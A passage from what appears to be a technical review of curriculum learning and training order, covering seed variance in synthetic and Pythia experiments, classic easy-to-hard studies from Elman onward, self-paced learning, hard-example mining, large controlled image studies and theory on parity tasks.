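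The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but the fine-tuned scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Guessing gives 0.06. Yang and Park counted a score above 0.205 as generalization, because models that never saw the two groups together could reach 0.20. By that standard, 216 of the 278 runs did not generalize, 47 generalized weakly, and 15 scored 0.30 or more. The range is wide because a few runs succeeded.

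Ordinary measurements did not identify the best runs in advance. Lower pretraining loss was associated with better scores (a correlation of −0.41), but only 2 of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 best. When Yang and Park started fine-tuning from checkpoints with nearly equal loss, the scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. Most models also fitted the training task well, with a median accuracy of 0.89 on questions within one group.

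Reshuffling the fine-tuning data affected scores much less than changing the pretraining seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen pretrained models with ten seeds each. The pretraining seed accounted for about 74% of the variance in scores. The standard deviation was 0.036 between pretrained models and 0.021 between fine-tuning runs of the same model. In a separate test of seven models chosen to cover the whole range of scores, only those near the 0.205 cutoff switched between good and bad across 14 fine-tuning seeds.

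One experiment tested whether the initial weights or the data order made a pretraining run successful by combining the initial weights from each of ten seeds with the data order from every other seed, for 90 new runs. A seed's original score predicted neither how its initial weights did with other orders (correlation −0.12) nor how its order did with other initial weights (0.02). Only two of the 90 new runs (2%) scored 0.30 or more, compared with 5% of the original 278, so reusing initial weights and data orders from successful runs worked no better than drawing new seeds. Each combination was run only once, so the grid is weak evidence about any one pairing, but it gives no sign of a data order that is good regardless of the initial weights. The BERT grids gave similar evidence.

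### Copying a good run's internal map

Yang and Park suspected that the network had learned a better internal map of the cities in successful runs. In a separate version of the experiment, they added each city's true coordinates to the network's internal activations throughout training. The score after fine-tuning rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they assigned the coordinates to the wrong cities, the score stayed at 0.17.

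They then tried to copy the map from a good run, the teacher, into a bad one. First they continued the bad model's pretraining with an added penalty

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

where h₅ stands for the activations after the fifth of six layers on text x, and θ for the model's weights. The penalty pulls the model's activations toward the teacher's. Then they fine-tuned with the penalty still on. Two bad models rose from below 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27. As a comparison, they trained the same models to match the teacher's predictions instead of its activations. The predictions came closer to the teacher's, but both fine-tuned scores stayed at 0.07.

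With 274 teachers and one bad model, teachers that scored higher when fine-tuning limited how far their activations could move generally produced larger gains (correlation 0.70). In a smaller comparison of 29 teachers, scores under plain fine-tuning did not predict the gains (correlation −0.21). The copied map therefore explains how well a model learns the task when it must keep its map, but it explains the 0.07-to-0.50 range from plain fine-tuning less directly.

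Another set of models was pretrained on data in which no statement linked a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. These models learned two separate maps, and none of 30 fine-tuning runs generalized across the groups. Yang and Park then trained such models on the missing cross-group statements after pretraining, and none of 25 runs generalized. Mixing in earlier data did not help either. Copying the activations of a teacher model that had seen both groups together raised the score to 0.32. The cross-group statements helped when they were part of pretraining but hardly at all when added afterward, although the two schedules differed in more than order.

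As a check on real language models, Yang and Park used Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two small open models that each have ten public pretraining runs with different seeds. They trained the models on facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in, then tested whether the models could name the person's country. For 160 of the 400 people, training had included the separate facts but never the combined question. Accuracy on these people ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the ten Pythia-160M seeds and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the ten Pythia-410M seeds. Copying deep-layer activations from a strong seed into the weakest 160M model raised its accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40, compared with 0.26 for a control that held the model to its own original activations. In the 410M models, copying activations in layers 20 and 22 of 24 beat the control in 22 of 24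 settings, but copying them in shallow layers did not help.

The Pythia check shows that copying can work outside the synthetic world, but the ranges across seeds come from only ten seeds per model size, with one fine-tuning run each. It is unclear whether large models vary as much. Even in the synthetic world, copied maps scored far below the 0.90 reached with true coordinates, and no simple measurement of a pretrained model reliably identified the good ones.

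### How many seeds a claim about order needs

These standard deviations allow a rough calculation. Suppose a researcher compares two orders with n runs each, the runs have standard deviation σ, and one order is truly better by δ. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

runs per order. Take Yang and Park's figure of σ = 0.021 for fine-tuning runs of one pretrained model, and suppose that a fine-tuning curriculum raises accuracy by 0.02. The formula gives about 18 runs per order. With a single run of each, the worse order would come out ahead about one time in four. With three runs of each, the usual number in papers that repeat runs at all, it would still do so about one time in eight.

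Testing a claim about pretraining order takes more runs. Each score now varies with both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed, so σ = √(0.036² + 0.021²) ≈ 0.042, and detecting the same gain of 0.02 takes about 70 pretraining runs per order. Fine-tuning each pretrained model ten times and averaging the scores lowers this only to about 54, because most of the variation comes from pretraining. Detecting a gain of 0.10 would take about four pretraining runs per order.

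Sellam and colleagues recommend paired comparisons where the design allows them. If two training orders differ only in the fine-tuning stage, the researcher can start both from the same pretrained checkpoint, which removes variation between checkpoints from the comparison. Repeating this with several checkpoints shows whether a gain comes from the procedure or is specific to one checkpoint.

The formula assumes that scores cluster around an average, so it fits poorly when each run learns one of two rules, as in Qin and colleagues' experiments. If a curriculum raises the share of runs that learn the better rule from 50% to 70%, detecting the change takes about 90 runs of each order. Even if a behavior appears in none of 30 runs, its true rate could be as high as 10%.

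## How easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and self-paced training work

Ordering training examples by difficulty came into neural-network research through the study of how children learn language. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an invented language modeled on English. Verbs had to agree with their subjects, and sentences could contain relative clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network was recurrent, meaning its internal state after each word was an extra input for the next, giving it some memory of the sentence so far.

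When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, it did not master even the training sentences. Elman then divided training into five phases, each with 10,000 new sentences. The first phase used only simple sentences, and the number of complex sentences rose by 2,500 in each later phase until all were complex. After five epochs per phase, the network also predicted well on sentences it had not seen in training.

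A second version used the full language throughout and limited the network's memory instead. At first the program reset the internal state after every third or fourth word. It lengthened the window between resets in each phase and finally stopped resetting. The results were as good as in the first version, although the opening phase took 12 epochs. Elman argued that with a short window the network could use only simple sentences and fragments, so in both versions it learned basic categories, such as noun, verb and plural, before long-range dependencies.

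Elman also gave a reason why early data should have a lasting effect. Each unit in the network had an output a between 0 and 1, and the changes to its incoming weights were proportional to the slope of its activation function, a(1 − a). The slope is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at a = 0.99. Outputs start near 0.5 and move toward 0 or 1 as the weights grow, so later errors change the weights less. Most networks today use activation functions that do not flatten at both ends, so this explanation does not directly apply to them.

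The same rigidity can make it harmful to start with simple data. Elman's example is exclusive-or, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the network doesn't see the case where both inputs are 1 until late in training, it typically learns ordinary "or", which fits the other three cases. It then fails to correct itself when the fourth case is added.

### The failure to confirm Elman's result

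Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, trained a similar network on similar languages and found no benefit from starting with simple sentences. They added restrictions on meaning, such as that only dogs bark, and varied how often these restrictions linked a noun to the clause describing it. For each of six kinds of grammar, they compared 26 epochs on the full language with a schedule of the same length that began with simple sentences. They ran each combination 20 times and averaged the best 16 runs. The simple-first schedule never did better, and it fell further behind as the meaning restrictions made the language more like English.

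Rohde and Plaut found one exception, a language in which every sentence was complex and nothing in the main clause depended on the embedded clause. For that language, starting with simple sentences cut the error from 0.105 to 0.064. With training settings close to Elman's, training on the full language from the start still worked better, but the squared error was 0.088, compared with 0.0042 under Rohde and Plaut's own settings. Poor settings could therefore explain why Elman's network failed when trained on the full language, but not why it succeeded when it started with simple sentences.

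Rohde and Plaut's longer paper, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), concluded that limited memory was also unnecessary. They argued that recurrent networks learn short-range patterns first anyway and build longer-range ones on them. Simplified input lets the network form inefficient representations that it must later rebuild.

### Easy examples as a smoothed problem

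Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) named the approach in *Curriculum Learning* and connected it to continuation methods, an older family of techniques for minimizing losses with many local minima. A continuation method first minimizes a heavily smoothed version of the loss that keeps only its broad shape, then gradually reduces the smoothing while keeping the solution at a local minimum. They proposed that training on easy examples first is like minimizing the smoothed loss first. If the loss has a single minimum, the only possible benefit of this ordering is faster training, but if it has many, the ordering might also lead to a better one.

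Their formal definition treats a curriculum as a gradual reweighting of the data. At stage s, which runs from 0 to 1, the program draws example z with probability

Q_s(z) ∝ W_s(z) P(z)

where P is the final training distribution and W_s(z) is a weight between 0 and 1. All the weights equal 1 at the end. The definition requires the entropy of Q_s, a measure of how varied the data is, to keep rising, and it does not allow any example's weight to fall. Elman's schedule does not meet this definition, because the simple sentences disappeared by the last phase.

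Bengio and colleagues tested a two-stage curriculum on images of shapes. A network with three hidden layers trained first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and then on rectangles, ellipses and triangles of every kind. Switching halfway through the 256 epochs allowed worked best of the points they tried. They also trained a network on both datasets mixed together, because the baseline had trained on only one. The mixed-data network still had significantly higher error than the curriculum network.

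### Scoring and pacing

The shapes came with an obvious easy subset, but most datasets do not. The general procedure, as Wu and colleagues set it out, needs a scoring function s, which gives each example a difficulty score, and a pacing function g, which controls how much of the data is available:

1. Compute s(x) for each of the N training examples.
2. Sort the examples from easiest to hardest for a curriculum, or from hardest to easiest for an anti-curriculum.
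3. At step t, draw a random batch from the first g(t) examples in the sorted list.

Three scores are common.

| Score | How to compute it | An easy example has |
|---|---|---|
| Reference loss | Train a model on the same data and record its loss on each example | A low loss |
| Learned epoch | Find the epoch from which a model gets the example right and never gets it wrong again | An early epoch |
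| Consistency score | Train many models on random samples that exclude the example, then average how often they get it right | A high score |

If a model classifies a photograph correctly in epoch 3, wrongly in epoch 4 and correctly from epoch 7 on, the photograph's learned epoch is 7. A high consistency score means an example is easy, whereas high values of the other two measures mean it is hard, so the program has to reverse the consistency score before sorting.

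Wu and colleagues found that these scores ranked a set of small photographs in much the same order, except for the loss of one network after 180 epochs, probably because it had memorized the training set and had almost no loss on any photograph. Networks also learn photographs in a fairly consistent order without any curriculum. This held across 142 combinations of network and training method, although the order was more similar among convolutional networks, which are designed for images, than between them and fully connected ones. An easy-first schedule hardly changed this order, whereas a hard-first schedule did. In that sense, random shuffling already produces something like a curriculum, as Rohde and Plaut had argued for sentences.

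Two numbers describe most pacing functions. The initial fraction b is the share of the data available at the start, and a is the fraction of training that passes before all the data is available. Between these points the set can grow in a straight line, in a single jump or along a curve. For a straight line over T steps,

g(t) = N [b + (1 − b) t/(aT)] until t = aT, and g(t) = N afterward

For example, a program might train on a set of 50,000 photographs for 100 rounds, drawing 50,000 photographs in each round, with b = 0.2 and a = 0.8. It would start by drawing from only the easiest 10,000, then have 30,000 available after 40 rounds and all 50,000 after 80.

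This schedule also changes how often each photograph appears. A photograph in the easiest fifth appears about 181 times on average, while the single hardest photograph appears about 20 times. With random shuffling, both would appear 100 times. An anti-curriculum with the same pacing reverses the imbalance. If a is greater than 1, training ends before the last examples become available.

### Self-paced learning

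A fixed score may not match how difficult an example is for the network at a given point in training. In *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010) instead select examples using the model's current loss. They developed the method for models that must infer something unlabeled, such as the position of a car in a photograph labeled only "car", but it applies to any loss.

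Let Lᵢ be the current loss on example i, and let vᵢ be 1 if the program keeps the example and 0 if it leaves it out. Training minimizes

Σ vᵢLᵢ − λ Σ vᵢ = Σ vᵢ(Lᵢ − λ)

over both the model's weights and the choices vᵢ. (Kumar and colleagues write 1/K for λ and add a term that keeps the weights small.) Without the λ term, the cheapest choice would be to leave out every example. With it, keeping an example adds Lᵢ − λ to the total, which lowers the total exactly when Lᵢ is below λ.

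For four examples with losses 0.2, 0.6, 1.1 and 2.5, the last column of the table shows the weights from a softer variant in *Robust Sparse Coding via Self-Paced Learning* (2017). This variant gives example i the weight 1 − Lᵢ/λ if its loss Lᵢ is below λ, and 0 otherwise.

| λ | Losses of the kept examples | Σ vᵢ(Lᵢ − λ) | Soft weights of the four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.60, 0, 0, 0 |
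| 1 | 0.2, 0.6 | −0.8 − 0.4 = −1.2 | 0.80, 0.40, 0, 0 |
| 3 | All four | −2.8 − 2.4 − 1.9 − 0.5 = −7.6 | 0.93, 0.80, 0.63, 0.17 |

At λ = 1, adding the third example would raise the total from −1.2 to −1.1, so the program leaves it out.

The program alternates between selecting the examples whose loss is below the threshold λ, with the model's weights held fixed, and training on those examples. After each round it raises λ, by 30% in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, until the selection includes every example. The losses also change as the model trains. If training on the first two examples lowers the third one's loss from 1.1 to 0.9, that example enters at λ = 1 without any change in the threshold. An example whose loss rises above λ can drop out again, which Bengio and colleagues' definition of a curriculum would not allow.

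The starting value of λ matters. At λ = 0.1, the program would keep none of the four examples and learn nothing. Kumar and colleagues first trained on all the data for two rounds, so that the losses would be somewhat informative, and then set the threshold to admit more than half of the examples.

### The case for hard examples

An example that the model already gets right contributes little to the gradient. For a classifier whose loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label, the gradient with respect to the correct label's output score has size 1 − p. That size is 0.92 at a loss of 2.5 (p = 0.08), 0.18 at a loss of 0.2, and 0.01 at a loss of 0.01. In a batch with 120 examples at a loss of 0.01 and eight at 2.5, the eight supply about 86% of the total gradient size, although most of the computation goes to the other 120.

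Hard-example mining avoids this waste by training on the examples with the highest current loss. If it selected two of the four examples above, it would take those with losses 1.1 and 2.5, while self-paced learning at λ = 1 takes the other two. Focal loss emphasizes hard examples more gradually by multiplying each example's loss by (1 − p)^γ. With γ = 2, the multiplier is 0.84 for the hardest of the four and 0.03 for the easiest. *A Mathematical Foundation for Robust Machine Learning based on Bias-Variance Trade-off* (2021) combines both approaches in one weighting formula, where a negative γ favors easy examples and a positive γ favors hard ones. It also describes a schedule that favors easy examples at first and hard ones at the end.

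Kumar and colleagues compared anti-curricula to a form of active learning in which the learner requests labels for the examples closest to its decision boundary, because those are the most informative. Hard examples can also keep a network from settling on a wrong rule. In Elman's exclusive-or example, only the withheld case distinguishes "exclusive or" from "or", so a network that trains on it from the start is more likely to learn the right function.

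Preferring easy examples and preferring hard ones need not conflict, because an example can be hard for any model, even a fully trained one, or hard only for the network at its current stage. A training program could prefer examples that are easy for a trained model and, among those, pick the ones on which the current network still has a high loss. *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2019) gives a theoretical analysis in which self-paced learning and hard-example mining can both help. In this analysis, a curriculum makes the loss surface steeper without moving its lowest point.

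### How each method can fail

Difficulty scores often measure something other than difficulty, such as labeling errors. A cat photograph labeled "dog" has a high loss, so a hard-first schedule starts with such mistakes and repeats them most often. An easy-first schedule delays them, and filters them out if it never reaches the end of the list. When Wu and colleagues scrambled 20% or 60% of the labels, the best schedules never trained on the noisy examples. Gains from such schedules come from discarding data, so they are weak evidence about the effect of order. Bengio and colleagues reduced a simple classifier's error from 17.1% to 16.3% by filtering alone, training it only on points on the correct side of the ideal boundary.

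Sorting by a difficulty score can also group examples by category or source. If airplanes are easier to recognize than cats, the first fifth of the sorted list may be mostly airplanes, and a network trained on it will learn to answer "airplane" too often. Sorting each category separately and taking the same share of each prevents this. Text is harder to balance because its sources differ in many ways at once. In Elgaar and Amiri's training data, for example, sorting by word frequency moved programming sites to the front.

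Self-paced learning can reinforce the model's early errors. A network that has learned "or" instead of "exclusive or" has a low loss on three cases and a high loss on the fourth, so the threshold excludes the one case that would correct it. Raising λ eventually brings the case back, but by then the network may no longer be able to adjust. Kumar and colleagues' method ends with ordinary training on all the data, so, like ordinary training, it is guaranteed to reach a local minimum or a saddle point, but not any particular one. A mislabeled example causes the opposite problem once the network has memorized it, because its loss is then low and the program treats it as easy.

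A network can also forget easy material once it leaves the data stream. Wu and colleagues' curriculum avoids this by keeping the easy examples available throughout, but this leads to the heavy repetition in the photograph example. Easy examples don't return in schedules like Elman's, which replace easy data with hard data, or in a single pass through text sorted from easy to hard, unless the developer adds replay. Hard-example mining partly corrects for forgetting, because an easy example that the network begins to get wrong has a high loss again and returns to the batches. This works only if the program keeps computing losses on examples it isn't training on, which uses up part of the computation that mining was supposed to save.

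## Ordering by difficulty in supervised learning: faster training or a better model

A curriculum may let a network match the accuracy of random shuffling in fewer steps, or reach a higher accuracy than random shuffling would however long training ran. Most of the controlled evidence is for faster training. The evidence for a better final model comes mainly from small datasets and from artificial tasks in which the easy examples reveal which inputs matter.

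### The largest controlled test

In 2020, Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 networks on four sets of photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 small training photographs, in 10 and 100 categories respectively. FOOD101 has 75,000 larger photographs of dishes, and FOOD101N has 310,000 with less reliable labels.

The main experiment used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and tested 180 pacing functions from six families of curves with each of three orders: easy first, hard first and random. The share of the data available at the start ranged from 0.25% to 80%, and the full set became available between 1% and 160% of the way through training. The categories stayed balanced as the set grew.

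After 35,200 steps, none of the orders significantly beat the best of the 180 groups of ordinary runs. Many schedules of all three kinds did beat the average of the ordinary runs, but some would do so by luck. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, averages of three runs have a standard deviation of σ/√3, and the best of 180 such averages lies about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, or 1.6σ. With σ = 0.3 percentage points, the best of 180 schedules that had no effect would look almost half a point better than ordinary training.

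The control, a training set that grew at the same pace but in random order, did about as well as the two sorted orders. It had the best average on CIFAR-10 and the best single run on CIFAR-100. Sorting by difficulty therefore added nothing to the small benefit of growing the training set.

Two features of the design limit this conclusion. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy only on ordinary test photographs, so they would have missed differences in out-of-distribution behavior. They also used the same initial learning rate, 0.1, for every schedule, although a small starting set may need a different one. They caution that testing many schedules meant testing less variety in tasks and model sizes.

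### Short budgets and wrong labels

Easy-first training did help when the network had little time or many of the labels were wrong.

| Photographs | Steps (epochs) | Schedules per order | Easy first against ordinary shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 35,200 (100) | 180 | No significant gain |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 17,600 (50) | 180 | No gain |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 1,760 (5) | 180 | Better |
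| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 352 (1) | 180 | Better, by more |
| CIFAR-100 with 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of labels scrambled | 35,200 (100) | 180 | Better at every noise level |
| FOOD101 | 29,600 (100) | 180 | No significant gain |
| FOOD101 | 1,480 (5) | 72 | Better |
| FOOD101N | 121,100 (100) | 72, one seed each | Better |

The hard-first order did not help at the short budgets. But at 352 steps the random-order control also beat ordinary shuffling consistently, so part of the gain came from training on a small set of photographs, easy or not. Many of the best schedules at that budget kept the set small for much of the run. A schedule that used only the easiest tenth of the photographs for all 352 steps would show each of them about ten times, while ordinary shuffling would show every photograph once.

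Wu and colleagues chose short training budgets partly to imitate large text models, for which many epochs are impractical. The comparison is imperfect because a model trained on each document only once does not repeat a small set of easy documents, so a gain that depends on repetition might not appear.

To explain why curricula help when training is short or labels are scrambled, Wu and colleagues recomputed the difficulty scores under those conditions. After 30 epochs, many photographs had a loss near zero even when the network had not trained on them. The losses were higher after five epochs or one, and with more label noise. More of the data is then hard for the network, and starting with the easier part can help.

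At 20% and 60% label noise, the best schedules were the ones that never reached the mislabeled photographs. No starting share in the sweep matched 40% noise, but the easy-first order still performed best there, so a gain does not require filtering out exactly the wrong labels.

### The order in which networks learn anyway

Sorting may add so little partly because shuffled training already has an implicit curriculum, in that networks learn examples in a similar order whatever the shuffle. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found this for both training and test examples on many image benchmarks and one text benchmark. Networks of different designs learned the same examples first, and the more powerful ones then learned additional examples.

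The order depends on the data as well as the network design. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall constructed artificial datasets on which networks of the same design no longer agreed on the order. They also found that other learning methods could learn the same real dataset in a different order from neural networks. They suggest that the shared order reflects how neural networks discover structure in natural data.

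Of the orders that Wu and colleagues imposed, only hard-first changed this sequence much. In standard training on these photographs, hard-first schedules still reached about the same final accuracy as the others.

### Why earlier experiments found gains

Two earlier studies reported better final accuracy, not just faster training. In the shapes experiment by Bengio and colleagues, the network that trained on simple shapes first had lower error on general ones. The team chose the learning rate and network size that worked best without a curriculum and kept them for the curriculum runs, so weak tuning of the baseline does not explain this result. They also used 20 seeds for every point at which training switched from simple to general shapes.

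Their mixed-data control reached about the same error as a curriculum that switched after 16 epochs instead of 128. The test set contained only general shapes. The curriculum network finished training on such shapes, while the mixed network kept training on extra squares and circles until the end. The curriculum's closer match to the test data late in training may explain some of the remaining gap. A control that ended on general shapes after mixed training would have tested that.

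*On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* reports gains on real photographs. Hacohen and Weinshall took a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, trained a simple model on its internal features, and used that model's confidence to rank the photographs by difficulty. They then trained a fresh network, starting with a small set of easy photographs that grew exponentially. In the main test, they trained the network on 2,500 photographs to distinguish five kinds of small mammals. Over 50 repetitions, it learned faster and reached higher final accuracy than with ordinary shuffling, a growing set in random order, or a hard-first order.

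*Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* (2018), which this paper builds on, had not tuned learning rates separately for each condition. Starting with a small set of examples acts like a higher learning rate, so a curriculum can look good only because the baseline's rate was too low. Hacohen and Weinshall therefore tuned the rate in each condition. For ordinary training they used a finer search, with about as many settings in total as for the curriculum. They chose settings on validation photographs and confirmed the results on separate test photographs.

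With that tuning, the random-order control performed like ordinary training, while the curriculum beat both. The best learning rates for the control and the curriculum were also very similar. The baseline therefore seems unlikely to explain the small-mammals result. It could still account for some of the gains on the full CIFAR datasets, where the study used only five repetitions with its small network and three with a larger one, VGG, which benefited less.

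Hacohen and Weinshall's results probably differ from Wu and colleagues' for several reasons. The small-mammals task had about a twentieth as many photographs as Wu and colleagues' CIFAR runs, and Hacohen and Weinshall found larger gains on harder tasks. Their main difficulty score also drew on a much larger dataset, but a score from an ordinary copy of the same network, trained once without a curriculum, raised accuracy by a similar amount, although less reliably. A self-paced score, based on the network's current loss, lowered accuracy throughout training.

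Hacohen and Weinshall also compared the gradients of the easiest 250 photographs with those of random sets. Easy sets chosen using three pretrained classifiers had similar average gradients, but these pointed in a different direction from the average gradient over all the data. Gradients within an easy set varied much less than within a random set. They concluded that the curriculum steers the weights toward different local minima. Most of the benefit came at the start of training, and a single jump from a small easy set to the full data worked almost as well as a gradual schedule.

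More recent work tries to fit the difficulty score to the learner. In *Level Up*, Inamdar and Anderson (2026) test each problem on a series of increasingly able models and select the problems that become steadily easier as ability rises. They report that training on these problems from easier to harder is the most efficient way to bring a model to the next level of ability. For language models, *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) and *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) each compare training orders with the training budget held fixed.

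### When order changes only the speed

For simple models, theory explains why easy examples can speed up training without changing the final model. *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions* (Weinshall, 2018) defines an example's difficulty as the loss the best possible model would have on it. In linear regression and a common kind of linear classifier, training on harder examples moves the model toward the best one more slowly, on average.

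To see why, suppose a model has a single weight whose best value is 1 and whose current value is 0, and each step moves it a fifth of the way toward the label of one example. A perfectly easy example has a label of 1, so the weight moves to 0.2, and its squared distance from the best value falls from 1 to 0.64.

In harder examples, the labels fall above or below the best value by the same amount. If that amount is 1, half the labels are 0 and leave the weight unchanged, and half are 2 and move it to 0.4. The average squared distance is then (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68, slightly worse than with the easy example. If the amount is 3, the weight moves to −0.4 or 0.8 and the average squared distance stays at 1, so training on these examples makes no progress on average.

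The same numbers show why hard-example mining can also work. Of the examples that miss by 1, the one with label 0 has no current loss, so it doesn't change the weight. The one with label 2 has a high loss and moves the weight in the right direction. Weinshall proved that, among examples of equal ideal difficulty, expected progress rises with current loss.

These results assume convex losses and concern only the rate of progress.

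Hacohen and Weinshall derived a related result without assuming convexity. They replaced the average loss with an average utility U(θ), where each example contributes e^(−loss), and let p be the sampling probabilities that the curriculum sets. The curriculum then maximizes

U_p(θ) = U(θ) + Cov(U_θ, p)

where the covariance, summed over the examples, is high if the model does well on the examples that the curriculum favors. If the best model for the full data also has the highest covariance, it remains the best model under the curriculum, and every other model falls at least as far below it as before. The assumption holds, for example, if the probabilities come from the best model's own losses and the spread of utilities is about the same for all plausible models. The result covers only the global optimum. Training a deep network may stop at a local one, and the theory does not determine which.

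### Easy examples that remove irrelevant inputs

In *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021) studied a model in which easy examples have a clear advantage. A fixed one-layer network, the teacher, labels each input by the sign of a weighted sum of its components, and a second network, the student, learns from the labels. The teacher ignores half of the components, which are zero in easy examples and random noise in hard ones.

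Bengio and colleagues had simulated a similar task in 2009, with 200 training examples and 500 repetitions, and found significantly lower error with easy examples first. Saglietti and colleagues instead derived equations for the average behavior of very large networks. The student's accuracy is

½ + (1/π) arcsin( R / √(T(Q_r + ΔQ_i)) )

R is the overlap between the student's relevant weights and the teacher's, T is the squared size of the teacher's weights, and Q_r and Q_i are the squared sizes of the student's relevant and irrelevant weights. Δ is the variance of the irrelevant inputs.

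Suppose that the student's relevant weights point in the right direction but its irrelevant weights are just as large. It gets every easy example (Δ = 0) right, but only 75% of hard examples (Δ = 1). During the easy stage, the irrelevant inputs are zero and give the irrelevant weights no gradient, so the student can align its relevant weights without fitting noise.

Saglietti and colleagues found that when the student model used each example once, easy-first training beat random order for every dataset size they tried, provided that they tuned the learning rate and other settings for each order. The main benefit was speed, and the gain in final accuracy was modest. Hard-first training also beat random order in some cases, and it beat easy-first training when there was little data and few easy examples, possibly because very noisy data disrupts learning whenever it comes, so the student uses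 the clean examples better at the end. Hard-first was also the best order when the initial weights were large. They suggest that such differences in settings might explain why published results conflict.

When the student instead trained to convergence on each part of the data in turn, starting with the easy examples had no lasting benefit. The regularized loss is convex, so the final weights depend only on the last part of the data.

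Saglietti and colleagues then added a penalty to the second stage,

(γ/2) ‖W₂ − W₁‖²

where W₁ stands for the weights at the end of the first stage, W₂ for the current weights, and γ for the strength of the penalty. It pulls the student back toward what it learned first. With γ tuned, the easy-first order gave higher accuracy than training on all the data at once. The hard-first order nearly always came second, also ahead of the baseline. Part of the gain must therefore come from treating clean and noisy examples separately, regardless of which came first.

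The benefit was largest when few inputs were relevant and the share of easy examples was similar to the share of relevant inputs. When more than half of the inputs were relevant, splitting the data could do more harm than good. Saglietti and colleagues repeated the test with pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs in which the right-hand picture was a distraction and its contrast set the difficulty. A one-layer network with the penalty did better on the hard pairs after a curriculum, especially when most of the data was easy. These gains came from combining the order with a changed loss, so ordinary training with the same order might not produce them.

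### Parity tasks

The clearest theoretical case for ordering training examples comes from parity, a task that is very hard to learn by gradient descent. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network must learn which k positions determine the label. With d = 100 and k = 5, there are about 75 million possible sets of positions.

In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) studied datasets that mix a few sparse inputs, which are mostly +1, with many dense inputs, where each position is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If a sparse input has a single −1, the label is −1 exactly when that −1 is at a relevant position, so a few such examples reveal which positions matter. In a dense input, no single position gives any information about the label.

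Let μ be the average value of a number in a sparse input, so that μ = 0.98 means that about one in a hundred is −1. The covariance between one position and the label is

μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1) for a relevant position, and 0 for any other

For μ = 0.98 and k = 5, the covariance is about 0.037. For dense inputs, μ = 0, so the covariance is zero at every position. If sparse inputs make up 1% of the data, more than half of random batches of 64 contain none. The dense inputs add only noise to the signal from the sparse ones. The curriculum trains first on sparse inputs alone, then on all the data. It identifies the sparse inputs by counting −1s, which does not require knowing which positions matter.

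Abbe and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with this curriculum can learn any parity of fixed size k in a number of steps roughly proportional to d. The proof assumes a simplified training procedure that trains the first layer only on the sparse inputs and the second layer only on the full data, and uses each example at most once. It also uses a loss under which, on average, only the weights of relevant positions move.

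For ordinary shuffling, they proved a limit on accuracy after T steps of gradient descent with added noise:

accuracy ≤ ½ + (TPA/τ) · √(1/C(d,k) + c·ρ²μ^(4k) + 1/B)

P is the number of parameters, A the largest gradient value allowed, τ the noise level, B the batch size, ρ the share of sparse inputs and c a constant that depends on k. C(d,k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of d. The square root is small when there are many possible sets of positions, sparse inputs are rare and batches are large. If k is at least 6 and ρ is below roughly 1/d³, the network is still close to random guessing after as many steps as the curriculum needs.

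This result is also about speed. The limit rises with the number of steps, T, so shuffled training might still succeed if run for longer. The result covers only gradient descent with added noise, because no comparable proof exists for ordinary gradient descent.

Abbe and colleagues' experiments give better evidence that the final model can differ. They trained all layers of a four-hidden-layer network together to compute the parity of five positions out of 100, using fixed training sets of 10,000 to a million examples and ten seeds per setting. Both the curriculum runs and the shuffled runs continued until the network fitted its training set. For some shares of sparse inputs, the curriculum runs needed fewer examples to reach nearly perfect accuracy on new inputs, and the advantage was largest when 1% of inputs were sparse. So at some dataset sizes, the shuffled network learned the rule less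 well even though it had fitted the same examples as the curriculum network.

The curriculum's advantage grew with k, the number of relevant positions. With 100,000 examples, models trained with the curriculum learned every parity tested, while shuffled training had more trouble as k increased. When half of the inputs were sparse, shuffled training included plenty of them anyway, and the curriculum took more steps than shuffling. When the "sparse" inputs were nearly as dense as the rest, the order made no difference.

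For targets that add two products together, the curriculum mostly helped with the shorter product. On ½(x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆), it hardly helped. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) proves that some curricula cannot learn a class of functions called Hamming mixtures in a finite number of steps. Even on artificial tasks designed to favor easy examples, the benefit depends on whether those examples contain the information the network needs for the hard ones.

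## Ordering by difficulty and by source in language-model training

Curricula work under different conditions in language-model pretraining than in most image experiments. The model trains on most text only once, and sorting text by difficulty also partly sorts it by source. Large developers publicly describe a different kind of ordering, in which they change the mix of sources near the end of pretraining. How well this works depends on the learning rate at that point.

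### Sorted text in pretraining

Elgaar and Amiri trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens in each of their four orders. They also trained a model with a billion parameters, but compared only the random and verb-variety orders because each run took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

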